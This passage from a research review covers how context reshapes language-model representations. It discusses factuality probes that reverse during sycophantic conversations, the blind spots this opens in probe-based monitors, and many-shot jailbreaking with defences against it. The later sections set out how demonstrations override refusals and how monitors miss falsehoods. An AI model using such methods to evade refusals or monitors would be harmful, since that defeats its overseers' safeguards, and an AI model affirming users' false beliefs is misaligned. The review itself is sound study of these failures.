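where $N(i)$ is the set of neighbours of word $i$. Arditi applied this formula once to 16 random vectors of 4,096 numbers each. Their first two principal components showed no structure beforehand and a clear four-by-four grid afterwards.

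The line *apple – car – bird* shows why this works. Let the words' original vectors be $a$, $c$ and $b$, all unrelated. After one step, *apple* becomes $a + c$, *bird* becomes $b + c$, and *car* becomes $c + \tfrac12(a + b)$. The new vector for *car* is halfway between the other two, so the three words lie on a straight line in the right order.

Individual activations also fitted this account. The activation for *math* tended to lie between the average for *math* and the average for the word before it, whether that word was *plane* or *egg*.

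Arditi notes two gaps in the explanation. The formula adds each vector unchanged, whereas real attention heads transform it first. And previous-token heads are active from the start of the text, but the grid becomes clear only after many tokens. In the original experiment, more data per word can't explain this delay, because the averages always came from the last 50 tokens.

### Repeated averaging

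A theory of averaging over the whole context may help explain the delay. In *Provable Low-Frequency Bias of In-Context Learning of Representations*, Yang, Tanaka and Hu (2025) assume that each word attends to some mixture of earlier copies of itself, its neighbours on the graph, all the words equally, and the first token. They do not try to explain why a model would attend this way, but these four patterns cover more than 70% of the attention connections they measured in a real model.

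Given this assumption, they prove that, as the text grows, all occurrences of a word within a layer settle on nearly the same vector, and that each successive layer then mixes this vector with those of the word's neighbours. This smooths out differences between neighbours and preserves patterns that change gradually across the graph.

For example, suppose ten words are arranged in a ring, and each layer replaces a word's vector with half of itself plus half of the average of its two neighbours' vectors. A pattern that rises and falls once around the ring keeps 90% of its size in each layer, and 37% after ten layers. A pattern that rises and falls twice keeps 65% per layer, but only 1.4% after ten. One that alternates from word to word disappears after one layer. The patterns that shrink most slowly are the coordinates of a circle, so a plot of what remains shows a ring.

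This could explain why the words' original meanings fade. The words are placed on the graph at random, so their meanings vary sharply from neighbour to neighbour, and averaging removes most of that variation. It also explains why the energy falls without reaching zero, since patterns that vary slowly across the graph survive the averaging. The squashed edges have a similar cause, because a word appears next to some neighbours more often than others, and the frequent ones count for more in the average.

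The theory's main result concerns a network with infinitely many layers and an infinitely long text, and the weekday example shows its limits in a real model. At layer 21, the order of the days learned in training was still the largest pattern, even though the new ring separated days that are normally adjacent.

Yang and colleagues also predicted that the model would be robust to mistakes in the text. They replaced 1% of the steps with jumps to random words, and after a long enough context the model's predictions contained no invalid steps. This fits their theory, but a model that simply copied the most frequent transitions would also ignore rare mistakes.

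### Does the model use the layout?

Even if the grid arises from averaging, later layers might still rely on it. To test this, Park and colleagues moved the activation of the last word in the text along the first two principal components to the average position of another word. They then checked whether the model predicted a neighbour of that other word. On the grid it did so 57% of the time, compared with 17% without the change. On the ring the rates were 61% and 20%. When they also moved the activation along a third component, the model predicted a neighbour 68% of the time on the grid and 77% on the ring.

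In *In context learning representations, byproduct or mechanism?*, Ransome (2026) found the three directions that best captured the grid over ten random walks and removed them from the activations. Accuracy fell from 89.4% to 69.5%, while removing three random directions left it at 89.7%. Ablating 32 of the heads that Arditi had identified reduced accuracy to 28%, and removing the three directions as well reduced it to 20%, close to chance. Ransome concludes that these heads help the model predict partly through the grid.

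Both experiments show that the model uses information in these directions. But the directions contain information about both how the words relate to one another and which word is which. An induction circuit needs to identify the current word to look up what followed it. If an experimenter blurs the difference between *apple* and *sand*, the circuit will make mistakes even if no part of the model uses the distances between words. The random directions are also a weak comparison, because three random directions out of 4,096 contain almost none of the variation between words. A more telling experiment would distort the layout but keep all the words easy to tell apart.

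### Two graphs in one context

To look for stronger evidence, Kowalyshyn and colleagues arranged the same 16 words in two graphs, a grid and a ring. They paired grid prompts with ring prompts that ended on the same word, then measured how far the model favoured that word's grid neighbours over its ring neighbours. They measured this as a difference in *logits*, the raw scores from which a model calculates its probabilities.

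They first used *activation patching*, which copies an activation from one run of the model into another. They copied the activation at the last word of the grid prompt into the same place in the ring prompt. On a scale from 0 for the model's usual preference on the ring prompt to 1 for its usual preference on the grid prompt, patching gave 0.60 at layer 16, 0.86 at layer 26 and 0.99 at layer 30. High values are expected near the end because the model has 32 layers and its prediction is almost complete by then.

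The patched activation also raised the scores of grid neighbours that had never appeared next to the last word in the ring prompt. At layer 30, these neighbours had a clear advantage. Kowalyshyn and colleagues treat this as evidence that the model isn't only replaying transitions it has seen. But the grid prompt did contain these transitions. It was 1,400 tokens long and its grid had 24 links, so the walk crossed each link about 58 times on average. The copied activation could have contained a prediction that an induction circuit made from those examples.

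Next they steered the model on new ring prompts, using multiples of the difference between its average activations in grid and ring contexts. The largest multiple recovered 0.449 of the grid prompt's preference. A random vector of the same length recovered 0.019, and a vector made from shuffled graph labels recovered -0.006. A single direction therefore carries information about the kind of graph in the context, and the model uses that information.

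It is less clear that this direction gives the model knowledge of the grid. The measure is the average logit of the grid neighbours minus that of the ring neighbours, so it rises if the grid logits rise or the ring logits fall. If the grid neighbours average 2 and the ring neighbours 8, lowering the ring neighbours to 5 halves the gap without raising any grid neighbour's logit. Steering might do this by weakening the copying of ring transitions. Consistent with that, Kowalyshyn and colleagues found it much harder to steer the model towards links that the ring prompt had not shown.

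They also combined the two graphs in one prompt, alternating between stretches of grid text and ring text. When each graph supplied half the text, some principal components of the words' average representations showed the grid and others showed the ring. They argue that copying local transitions would have produced a single blended picture. Principal components are always at right angles to each other, so the right angle between the two structures is not evidence by itself.

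Neighbour averaging can also produce two separate structures. Suppose seven words are arranged in a circle, with one ring linking each word to the next and another linking each word to the one two places along. If half the text comes from each ring, every word has four equally common neighbours. Applying Arditi's formula once to random vectors then puts the first ring in the first two principal components and the second ring in the next two, with about half as much variance. The weekday plots showed the same pattern, although there the first ring came from training.

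The result depends on the layouts. With 13 words, and a second ring that links words five places apart, the leading components match neither ring. Running the same calculation on the actual grid and ring would show whether averaging alone could explain the two structures in this experiment. Until that is done, the two structures aren't strong evidence against that explanation.

The energy measurements don't support the case for a learned map. Kowalyshyn and colleagues used a normalized energy that should fall as the representations match the graph better. Instead it rose from 0.785 in a short context to 0.828 in a long one, with an uncertainty of 0.076 on the second figure. Random vectors would give about 1.07, so both values suggest some structure, but not that it grew stronger with more text. Lightly averaging each word's vector with its neighbours' could produce similar values. For example,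 on a 16-word ring, adding a quarter of the neighbours' average to each random vector gives 0.84.

Kowalyshyn and colleagues conclude that the model both copies transitions and infers the overall structure. Their experiments show that information about the graph affects the model's predictions, but they don't rule out copying as the source of that information.

### Transitions the model has never seen

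Hosseini, Li and colleagues (2026) ran a more direct test in *Context Structure Reshapes the Representational Geometry of Language Models* by leaving some transitions out of the context. They gave each place on a hidden four-by-four grid four words with similar meanings, such as four animals or four foods. At each step of the walk, the text showed one of the current place's four words at random. For some pairs of linked places, they chose one word from each place and never put those two words next to each other in the text.

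When these transitions first appeared, Gemma-2-27B gave higher scores to words from neighbouring places than to other words. The improvement over a short context was 2.2 standard deviations, compared with 2.7 in the ordinary version of the task. An induction circuit that requires an exact match could not do this, because it had no example to copy.

Suppose *rain* and *snow* share one place in the grid, and *dog* and *horse* share the next. If the text contains *snow horse* but never *rain horse*, a circuit that matches similar words will still predict *horse* after *rain*, because it treats *rain* as similar to *snow*. In psychological terms, this is an exemplar model with moderate sensitivity. Hosseini and colleagues chose words that were already similar, so the model didn't need the grid to group them. Using unrelated words at each place would make a stricter test, since the model would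 have to learn the groups from the walk through the grid.

### Using the map for something else

Lepori and colleagues found that models often fail to continue a walk when it appears in the user's message. They also tested whether models could use the grid for a different task. After the walk, they showed the model up to ten pairs of words that followed a rule, such as pairing each word with the one two places below it on the grid. The model then had to apply the rule to another word.

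They tested three sizes of Gemma 3 and another open model, OLMo 2. On the four-by-four grid, the models were right about 40% of the time on both this rule and a rule that moved one place down. Choosing a random neighbour would score 33% on the one-place rule. Results on most other layouts were worse, and neither longer walks nor complete worked examples of the task helped much.

When the prompt listed the coordinates of every word, accuracy rose considerably, and some models exceeded 75% on the smaller grid, so the rule itself was not the main obstacle. The words' representations also matched the map less well in the example pairs than during the walk. The structure seems to have depended partly on the walk, as neighbour averaging would predict, since the words had different neighbours in the pairs.

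Lepori and colleagues tested Gemini 2.5 and GPT-5, reasoning models that write out intermediate steps before answering. These models did better but were not reliable. Some did fairly well when the words lay on a line, but accuracy fell sharply on grids. The Gemini models got nearly everything right when given the coordinates, so they struggled either to work out the map or to use the map they had worked out.

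How the prompt presents the task may also matter. *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs* (2026) reports that models can use such representations when the prompt demonstrates the whole task several times, each time with a new walk and its own example pairs. A word two places away on the grid sometimes appears two words later in the walk, which would let a model answer by copying, so the study excludes test pairs where this happened. Lepori and colleagues saw little benefit from a similar format with three demonstrations. Together, these results suggest that a representation a model doesn't use in one prompt may still be usable in another.

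### New positions and new meanings

A walk through the grid gives *apple* new neighbours, but it isn't evidence that apples have stopped being fruit. Graph tracing doesn't test the word's old meaning either, so that meaning could survive in parts of the activations that a two-dimensional plot leaves out. The ordinary order of the weekdays, by contrast, remained visible.

Each point on the plots is also an average that the researchers calculated over many occurrences of a word. Like a prototype, it is a summary that the model may never compute. The model computes a separate activation for each occurrence, and these activations differed depending on the preceding word. The grid that the averages form is therefore weak evidence that the model has formed a single new concept for each word.

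Better evidence would come from questions whose answers follow from the new meaning but can't be copied from the context. Lepori and colleagues devised such a task, and most models did poorly on it. David and Fomin's patching results are more favourable, though their models had an explicit rule. Arditi also cites work by Itay Yona and colleagues (2025) in which examples in the context changed what a word meant to a model in practice, so his explanation of the grid may not apply to every change in a representation.

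The geometry of a model's representations is therefore a poor guide to when context will override training. The weekday answers changed while the main pattern in the representations stayed the same, whereas Lepori and colleagues often found that representations changed without a change in the answers. Predicting an override requires using the answers themselves, or a direction in the activations that experiments have shown to control them.

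## How factuality and ethics representations shift during a conversation

Training doesn't teach a model where *apple* belongs on a hidden grid, so a context that places it there has little to override. Lampinen and colleagues studied concepts that training does shape, such as whether an answer is factual or an action is ethical, in conversations someone might plausibly have with a chatbot. By the end of some conversations, a factuality probe gave false answers higher scores than true ones.

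### The factuality direction and the margin score

Most of the experiments used Gemma 3 27B. The factuality probe is a logistic regression on the model's activations at the answers to yes/no questions. Yes was correct for half the questions and No for the rest, so the regression could not do well just by telling Yes from No.

The regression gives each answer a logit, which is positive if it classes the answer as factual and negative if not. The *margin score* is the logit of the correct answer minus the logit of the wrong one. Here are two made-up questions, both with the correct answer No, before and after a conversation about healing crystals:

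| Question | Context | Logit for No | Logit for Yes | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is the Earth larger than the Sun? | Empty | 3 | -2 | 5 |
| Is the Earth larger than the Sun? | After the conversation | 2 | -3 | 5 |
| Can crystals cure infections? | Empty | 2 | -1 | 3 |
| Can crystals cure infections? | After the conversation | -2 | 1 | -3 |

For the first question, both logits fall by 1, so the margin stays the same. A general shift towards "non-factual" therefore doesn't change the margin. Lampinen and colleagues saw such a shift after one conversation. For the second question, the wrong answer now has the higher logit, so the margin is negative. The average margin over both questions falls from 4 to 1 but stays positive, so it doesn't show the reversal. The researchers therefore scored general questions separately from questions about the conversation's topic.

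### Opposite day

The "opposite day" prompt asks for inverted answers, and the model's scripted reply follows the request by denying that it is opposite day. In the next two examples, the model says that the Fortune 500 companies are in Antarctica and that the Earth is a million times larger than the Sun. Within these few turns, the margins for factuality and ethics both went from positive to negative. Qwen3 14B showed the same reversals, though less clearly.

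One explanation is that the probe had learned to detect the answer the model would be expected to give. In ordinary prompts this is usually the true answer, so the regression cannot separate the two. Lampinen and colleagues therefore added opposite-day prompts, where the expected answer is the false one, to the fitting data and used the refitted probe to study longer conversations.

### Conversations about consciousness and chakras

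In one conversation, the user and the model discussed whether the model was conscious. Another concerned chakras, which some spiritual traditions describe as centres of energy in the body, and the model went along with the user's ideas. After each conversation, the refitted probe's margin was negative for questions about the topic but still positive for general facts. The model's own answers changed in a similar way:

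| Questions | Empty context | Opposite day | After consciousness conversation | After chakras conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0% | 11.8% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| The model's identity | 90.0% | 26.7% | 86.7% | 63.3% |
| Consciousness | 86.4% | 45.5% | 36.4% | not tested |
| Chakras | 77.8% | not tested | not tested | 0% |

The model got every question about chakras wrong, so the override was complete for that topic. Whether a language model is conscious is disputed, so accuracy on questions about it means agreement with the researchers' answer key.

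Opposite day produced a global change, while the conversations produced a local one. If the model had a single prototype of "factual" and the chakras conversation moved it, general facts should have been affected too. An exemplar model would predict the local change, because the earlier replies resemble questions about chakras much more than questions about astronomy. However, the researchers did not vary similarity by degrees, and results on questions about the model's identity also got worse after the chakras conversation. *How Context Shapes Truth* (2026) reports a related pattern for single statements, where relevant context usually changed the representation of truth more than random context did.

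The reversal appeared across the layers where the probe could read factuality. Lampinen and colleagues also found it with *Contrast-Consistent Search*, which needs no labels and looks for a direction that gives a statement and its negation probabilities adding up to 1. In 70 of 100 runs, this method found a direction that classified at least 90% of general questions correctly in a short prompt. After a conversation, these directions often did worse than chance, sometimes even on general questions.

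The reversal depended on model size. It was weaker in the 12-billion-parameter Gemma, and the 4-billion-parameter Gemma showed little change. The smallest model may have made less use of the conversation.

### Scripts, arguments and stories

Most of these conversations were prewritten, including Gemma's side. Some scripts came from earlier work with other models and others from Gemini 2.5, and the researchers changed only the names to fit. Reading a script was enough to reverse the margins, and the result was similar when Gemma wrote its own replies.

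In another script, two copies of a model argued about whether they were conscious, and the margins flipped back and forth as the model switched sides. The researchers also added a turn to the chakras conversation in which the user revealed that it was an evaluation and asked for a review, and the model criticised its earlier replies. The margin on chakra questions then moved most of the way back but did not become reliably positive. The margin on general fact questions fell slightly, although the model still answered 94.8% of those questions correctly.

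Stories changed the margins much less. The margins hardly moved after the model had supplied a science-fiction story about a civilisation inside the Sun. A story about a language model that gains consciousness, and that shares the tested model's name, moved them somewhat more, but still far less than the conversation about consciousness. This second story is the better comparison because it has the same subject as the conversation. It seems to matter that the model's own replies assert the false idea without presenting it as fiction, since mentioning the idea at length is evidently not enough to reverse the probe's output.

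### Steering at different points

Because the probe reads activations after the answer, changing those activations can't change the answer. For steering, Lampinen and colleagues fitted a separate direction to activations just before the answer, which predicted whether the model would say Yes. In an empty context, adding this direction made Yes more likely. After the chakras conversation, it made No more likely on the same questions, but after the consciousness conversation it still made Yes more likely.

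Steering can also have the opposite of its intended effect in short prompts. In *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026), this happened for between 29% and 43% of test items, depending on the type of prompt used to build the vector. But the chakras comparison used the same steering direction and the same questions with and without the conversation, so the conversation must have contributed to the reversal.

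### A changed concept, a role or a faulty probe

The reversed margins could mean that the model's concept of factuality has changed, or that the model is playing a character and represents claims as that character would see them. The probe may also have been measuring something that usually accompanies factuality all along, rather than factuality itself.

A context can change how concepts relate to one another inside a model. In *Persona Perspectives*, Kozlowski, Mintz and Lee (2026) gave Llama-3.1-8B a one-sentence instruction to respond as a liberal Democrat or a conservative Republican. They then placed its representations of 9,493 common words on two axes, one from liberal to conservative and the other from good to bad. Without a persona, words' positions on the two axes were almost uncorrelated (0.02). Under the liberal persona, words closer to "liberal" were also closer to "good" (a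 correlation of 0.75), while under the conservative persona, words closer to "conservative" were closer to "good" (0.79).

These changes also affected the model's judgements. When Kozlowski and colleagues steered the model along one axis, its ratings on other axes shifted too, and the active persona's geometry predicted these side effects better than the opposing persona's did. Fixed probes for truth and morality classified controversial claims differently depending on the persona. For moral positions that conservatives usually hold, the median probability of "acceptable" was 3 to 21% under the liberal persona and 67 to 97% under the conservative one. The probes stayed accurate on uncontroversial statements, except that one truth probe's accuracy fell from 97% to 88% under the conservative persona, so even this evidence for changed concepts mainly concerns contested cases.

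Lampinen and colleagues favour the role-playing explanation. The two-sided argument supports it best, because a lasting change of concept should not reverse with every speaker. The weak effect of stories also fits, since a narrator doesn't have to share a character's views. However, role-playing and conceptual change are compatible if the model plays a role by temporarily rearranging its concepts.

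Other experiments show that a model can play a role without much change in its representation of truth. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) had Llama 3.3 70B play historical figures such as Darwin, using either a description of the character or up to 32 biographical questions and answers. With the description, the model identified itself as the character every time. They probed the model's representations of false claims that the character would have believed, such as that a "luminiferous aether" carries light. These claims scored slightly higher for truth than other falsehoods on the same topics, but were still classified as false.

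Fine-tuning on in-character answers raised the probe's scores for the character's false beliefs by only 0.05, on a scale where the average false statement scores 0 and the average true one scores 1. The probe can detect larger shifts, since fine-tuning on bad medical advice, which can make a model misaligned well beyond medicine, raised its scores for falsehoods about historical atrocities by 0.28.

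It is unclear why a conversation about chakras should change the probe's readings so much more than a prompt to be Darwin. The models, questions and probes all differed. One possibility is that a historical role, like a story, is an obvious pretence, while the replies about chakras are presented as sincere. Sturgeon and colleagues placed each statement in the user's message instead of the model's reply, but moving it changed their results little, so this is unlikely to be the cause.

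A faulty probe is a serious possibility. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) tested published truth and lie probes on cases that separate truth from things that usually accompany it. In one test, the prompt asked for 7 + 6 in square brackets, but the correct answer was in round brackets and the wrong answer was in square ones. Each probe's score was its *AUROC*, the chance that it ranks a random true answer above a random false one. A score of 0.5 is chance, and 0 means that the probe always ranks false answers above true ones. On Llama 3.3 70B, a standard truth probe scored 0.07, so it was tracking whether the answer followed the instruction far more than whether it was true.

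The same problem affects the original opposite-day result, but Lampinen and colleagues' refitted probe should have largely avoided it. von Klinski and colleagues built a probe on a similar principle, with training data that included prompts demanding a wrong answer, such as "always answer with No" when the answer was Yes. They then gave models personas such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician, and compared true and false replies under the same persona prompt. The probe scored 0.976 on Llama 3.3 70B and 0.900 on Gemma 3 27B. Gemma's activations therefore still reflect the ordinary distinction between true and false while the model plays a character who rejects it. Scores were lower for some characters, such as 0.693 for a wizard from the Harry Potter books.

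That is evidence against a wholesale change of concept, at least for personas set by a short prompt. But the tests did not include long conversations, where Lampinen and colleagues' similar probe failed. Running the newer probe on the chakras conversation would help settle this. If it still favoured the true answers, the reversal would be specific to the older probe. If it reversed too, both probes might be tracking some other property that usually accompanies truth. Passing the known tests for this confusion does not rule it out. On Gemma 4 31B, a probe that scored at least 0.99 on all three of von Klinski and colleagues' tests fell to 0.171 on the personas.

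There is also some evidence that such directions are part of the model's reasoning, not just a by-product. In *Truth-value judgment in language models*, Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024) shifted a premise's representation along a truth direction, which also shifted the probe's reading for a conclusion that depended on the premise. Yet their probes also responded to irrelevant sentences, so a direction that plays a part in judging truth can still be an unreliable measure of it.

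The results fit the model temporarily adopting a role better than they fit a lasting change in what it treats as true. They don't show that the role explains the whole reversal, because Lampinen and colleagues could not test whether the representations they probed affected the answers.

### Monitors that rely on fixed probes

A developer might run a factuality probe on every reply and stop the conversation when the probe detects a falsehood. In the chakras conversation, the probe would tend to pass false replies and flag true ones. Occasionally testing the probe with general questions would not reveal the problem, because it still works on those. The test has to use questions about the conversation's topic.

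A probe can fail in a similar way without any conversation, depending on which layer it reads. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) fitted probes on simple statements such as "The city of Paris is in France" and tested them on negated ones. In layers 4 to 10 of Llama-3.1-8B, the probes were almost perfect on the simple statements but almost perfectly backwards on the negated ones. The error disappeared in the middle layers. A monitor's high accuracy on the kind of text used to fit it is therefore a poor guide to its accuracy on other text.

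Conversations are also difficult for probes of other concepts. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) lists long contexts and multi-turn data among the settings where activation probes struggle. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) tested probes for whether a request lacks information the model needs. Probes fitted on single messages scored between 0.20 and 0.55 on conversations in three of four models. Probes fitted on conversations scored about 0.93.

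Refitting the probes on conversations is therefore an obvious remedy, but a high score afterwards may be weak evidence that it worked. In the same study, a classifier using only the words of the user's messages scored 0.91, so the refitted probes may have relied on cues in the text. For factuality, developers would also need conversations on many topics in which the model's likely answer is sometimes true and sometimes false. Otherwise, the new probe could learn to detect the expected answer, as the old one did.

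### Habits that persist through a conversation

The chakras conversation kept moving in one direction, and each reply became part of the context for the next. *Old Habits Die Hard* (Simhi, Barez and colleagues, 2026), presented at the machine-learning conference ICML, measured how well a behaviour in one reply predicts the same behaviour in the next. It covered refusals, *hallucinations* (here, any wrong answer to a factual question) and *sycophancy* (deferring to the user). Three open models answered series of questions in which neighbouring questions were similar.

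For each behaviour, they estimated the probability that it continues once present, $P(+\mid+)$, and the probability that it stays absent once absent, $P(-\mid-)$. The sum is the *trace* of a table of transition probabilities:

$$P(+\mid+) + P(-\mid-) = 1 + P(+\mid+) - P(+\mid-).$$

The trace is 1 if the previous reply makes no difference. On SORRY-Bench, a set of harmful requests, the models refused 90% of the time after a refusal and 33% of the time after any other reply, so the trace was 1.57.

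Similar questions would produce some of this persistence even in a model with no memory, because two neighbouring requests may both be dangerous enough to refuse. Simhi and colleagues addressed this in Llama-3.1-8B by comparing replies to the same question after different previous replies. Adding up the probabilities they report gives much lower traces for refusal:

| Behaviour and dataset | Trace, three models | Trace with the question held fixed, Llama only |
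|---|---|---|
| Refusal, SORRY-Bench | 1.57 | 1.17 |
| Refusal, Do-Not-Answer | 1.59 | 1.05 |
| Sycophancy, user is right | 1.33 | 1.20 |
| Sycophancy, user is wrong | 1.14 | 1.13 |
| Hallucination, Natural Questions | 1.13 | 1.03 |
| Hallucination, TriviaQA | 1.12 | 1.03 |

The columns cover different models and questions, so the comparison is rough. It suggests that conversation history has a modest effect, and that much of the apparent persistence of refusals comes from the similarity of the questions.

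Simhi and colleagues also measured the angle between the average activation for replies that show a behaviour and the average for replies that don't. It was 34 to 67 degrees for refusals but only 6 to 14 for hallucinations. Across the 18 pairs of model and dataset, behaviours with larger angles tended to have higher traces, with a rank correlation of 0.78. When a model switched behaviour, its activations turned a mean of only 77% of the way from one average to the other. They describe this as a "geometric trap", in which the conversation confines the model's internal state to one region and makes the behaviour hard to change.

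The angle alone cannot explain a model's persistence. Shuffling the questions so that the topic kept changing removed most of the persistence but left the angles about the same. The large angle for refusals may also have a simpler cause, since the activations came from the first token of each answer and refusals tend to open with stock phrases.

GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, whose activations are not public, had traces between 1.02 and 1.14 for hallucinations. For sycophancy, their traces ranged from 0.99 for Opus when the user was wrong to 1.40 for Opus when the user was right.

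## When many demonstrations override refusals

A model learns to refuse during training, just as it learns the ordinary meaning of a label, so examples in the context may be able to override refusals too. A *jailbreak* is a prompt that gets a model to comply with a request it was trained to refuse. In *many-shot jailbreaking*, the prompt contains many demonstrations of an assistant complying with such requests. Researchers can plot compliance against the number of demonstrations and study the result as a learning curve.

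### The 2024 experiments

Anil, Durmus and colleagues (2024) measured this curve in *Many-shot Jailbreaking*, a study led by Anthropic researchers. They tested whether models, mostly Claude 2.0, would answer harmful requests, choose answers that fit traits such as psychopathy, and insult users who had asked harmless questions. Five shots had no effect, but 256 shots worked consistently. On harmful requests, the rate of harmful responses was still rising when the prompt reached about 70,000 tokens.

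Other developers' models behaved similarly. About 128 shots were enough to make Claude 2.0, GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2 70B and Mistral 7B adopt the malign personality traits. Developers have since replaced all of these models, so the shape of the curves now matters more than the shot counts.

### The power law

Because success rates can miss changes in probability, Anil and colleagues also measured the negative log-likelihood of harmful responses and fitted

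$$-E[\log P(\text{harmful response} \mid n\ \text{shots})] = C\,n^{-\alpha} + K.$$

The $E$ stands for an average over many questions and sets of shots. The constants have these meanings:

- $C$ is the part of the negative log-likelihood that more shots can remove, measured at one shot. A model that strongly favours refusal has a large $C$.
- $\alpha$ is the speed of learning. Each doubling of the shots multiplies the removable part by $2^{-\alpha}$, so with $\alpha = 0.5$ it shrinks by about 29%.
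- $K$ is the floor, which remains however many shots the prompt contains.

If $K$ is zero, the curve is a straight line on logarithmic axes, with slope $-\alpha$ and a height, or *intercept*, set by $C$. Anil and colleagues describe the intercept as the likelihood of a harmful response with no shots, but the formula gives an infinite value at $n = 0$, so the intercept describes the response after one shot. The evidence term in the belief dynamics model is based on curves of this kind.

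Such a curve doesn't always show the crossover point. For a question with two possible answers, override begins when the negative log-likelihood falls below $\ln 2$, or about 0.69. For a written response, the negative log-likelihood depends on the probability of one particular wording. If a response has 100 tokens and the model gives each a probability of 0.5, the total is 69, even if the model is certain to comply in some wording. In the tests on deception, the values were above 500. These values show how the model is learning, but researchers still have to sample replies to find out when it stops refusing.

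### Harmless tasks and larger models

Anil and colleagues found similar power laws on six harmless question-answering tasks, including logic puzzles and trivia. They inferred that many-shot jailbreaking probably relies on the same mechanisms as other in-context learning, which would make it hard to prevent without damaging useful learning.

The shared power-law shape is only modest evidence for a shared mechanism, because the same paper's analysis of simplified induction heads found two different mechanisms that both produce power laws. Evidence from interventions would be stronger, such as finding that the same attention heads are necessary for both kinds of learning.

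They also compared models of different sizes from the Claude 2.0 family. On many tasks, larger models had larger exponents, so they needed fewer shots to reach a given probability of a harmful response. Wei and colleagues similarly found that larger models follow reversed labels more readily. Learning better from context helps a model with useful tasks, but it also makes its trained refusals easier to override.

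### How safety training changed the curve

Anil and colleagues measured the power law at several stages of post-training, during both *supervised learning* on sample conversations and *reinforcement learning* from ratings of replies. Training raised the intercept, so harmful responses started out less likely, but it did not reduce the exponent. They also saw no significant change in $K$. (One caption says that training lowered the intercept, but a lower starting probability means a higher negative log-likelihood, as the main text has it.)

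They then trained models specifically to respond harmlessly to prompts with up to ten harmful shots. In tests with up to 30 shots, supervised learning again raised the intercept and left the exponent largely unchanged. Reinforcement learning on a smaller Claude 2.0 model had the same effect.

A made-up question with two answers shows why this delays override without preventing it. Suppose that $C = 4$, $\alpha = 0.5$ and $K = 0$ before training. The other columns change the curve in different ways:

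| Shots | Before training | Higher intercept ($C = 8$) | Lower exponent ($\alpha = 0.25$) | Higher floor ($C = 3$, $K = 1$) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02 | 0.0003 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| 8 | 0.24 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.13 |
| 32 | 0.49 | 0.24 | 0.19 | 0.22 |
| 128 | 0.70 | 0.49 | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| 512 | 0.84 | 0.70 | 0.43 | 0.32 |
| Crossover point | 33 | 133 | 1,109 | never |

The entries are probabilities of the harmful answer. Doubling $C$ makes it about 55 times less likely after one shot, but every later probability is the same as before training with a quarter as many shots. In general, when $K = 0$,

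$$N^* = \left(\frac{C}{\ln 2}\right)^{1/\alpha}.$$

A higher intercept can be enough if the context window is too short to hold $N^*$ shots. Long windows make this much harder. To keep the crossover point above 20,000 shots with $\alpha = 0.5$, $C$ must be about 98, which means a starting probability below $10^{-42}$. A larger exponent also cancels some of the benefit of training. With $C = 8$, raising $\alpha$ from 0.5 to 0.6 lowers the crossover point from 133 shots to 59.

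In the last column, the probability cannot exceed $e^{-1}$, or 0.37. Anil and colleagues therefore argue that an effective solution must either reduce the exponent or raise the floor. They tried only a few training methods, so their results don't rule out that training could do this.

### Narrow and varied demonstrations

In one experiment, the final question was always about deception and the demonstrations were about other topics. The attack failed when all the demonstrations came from a category on discrimination, but when they came from every category except deception, it worked about as well as it did with matching topics. Most of the other categories tested showed the same pattern.

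Demonstrations from a narrow range of topics failed, which fits an exemplar model better than a prototype model. If the language model had a single prototype of "comply with harmful requests", examples from any topic would shift it.

The success of the varied shots is harder to explain with an exemplar model. In the earlier example, a shot on the question's own topic has a similarity of 0.61 to it, and a distant shot has 0.14. A varied set needs an average similarity of 0.61 to match the baseline. If a third of its shots are about discrimination, with a similarity of 0.14, the rest must average 0.84, so they would have to resemble questions about deception more closely than other examples of deception do.

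A model that infers a general rule does not have this difficulty. The narrow shots fit both "comply with requests about discrimination" and "comply with all requests", while the varied shots rule out the first. This agrees with Chan and colleagues' finding that larger models rely more on rules when they generalise from context.

An exemplar model can produce the same result if its attention weights change. Because the shots vary in topic but not in response, the model could learn to ignore topic, which would make every shot more similar to the question. So the experiment is stronger evidence against exemplar models with fixed similarity than against exemplar models in general. It also can't show that narrow shots would fail at every length.

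### Training that flattened the curve

Ackerman and Panickssery (2025), in *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking*, got a more encouraging result with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Their first defence, *input sanitization*, strips user-submitted text of the special tokens that mark user and assistant turns, so the model can more easily tell an invented conversation from its own earlier replies.

Their second defence was to fine-tune the model on about 4,000 examples. Some contained many harmful demonstrations followed by an appropriate response. Others were ordinary conversations and number-sequence puzzles, which they included to preserve the model's normal abilities.

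They tested three sets of harmful questions and one set of insults. The table shows how often Claude 3.5 Sonnet judged the model's replies appropriate after 48 shots, or 28 for the third set. The last column gives the slope, which is the change in the logarithm of the negative log-likelihood with each doubling of the shots, after fine-tuning alone. A negative slope means harmful responses became more likely.

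| Test | No defence | Sanitization | Fine-tuning | Both | Slope after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful questions, set 1 | 56% | 99% | 98% | 98% | -0.011 |
| Harmful questions, set 2 | 71% | 100% | 99% | 100% | 0.010 |
| Harmful questions, set 3 | 79% | 100% | 96% | 100% | 0.002 |
| Insults | 4% | 27% | 100% | 99% | 0.001 |

Fine-tuning eliminated the downward slope on three of the four tests. Two of those three, the second and third question sets, came from sources outside the training data, so the model hadn't simply memorised the training questions.

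On the first set, the slope remained negative, so the formula still predicts eventual override. Ackerman and Panickssery estimate that jailbreaks would begin at about 256 shots, or 32,000 tokens, where the negative log-likelihood falls to 1. This estimate is rough, because with sanitization alone the negative log-likelihood was already slightly below 1 at 48 shots, yet 99% of the model's replies were appropriate.

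The two studies differ on whether fine-tuning can change the slope. Ackerman and Panickssery think their fine-tuning changed it because the training examples included sanitized attacks. They also suspect that sanitization worked partly because a small model has trouble interpreting unfamiliar turn markers, while a larger model might be able to interpret them.

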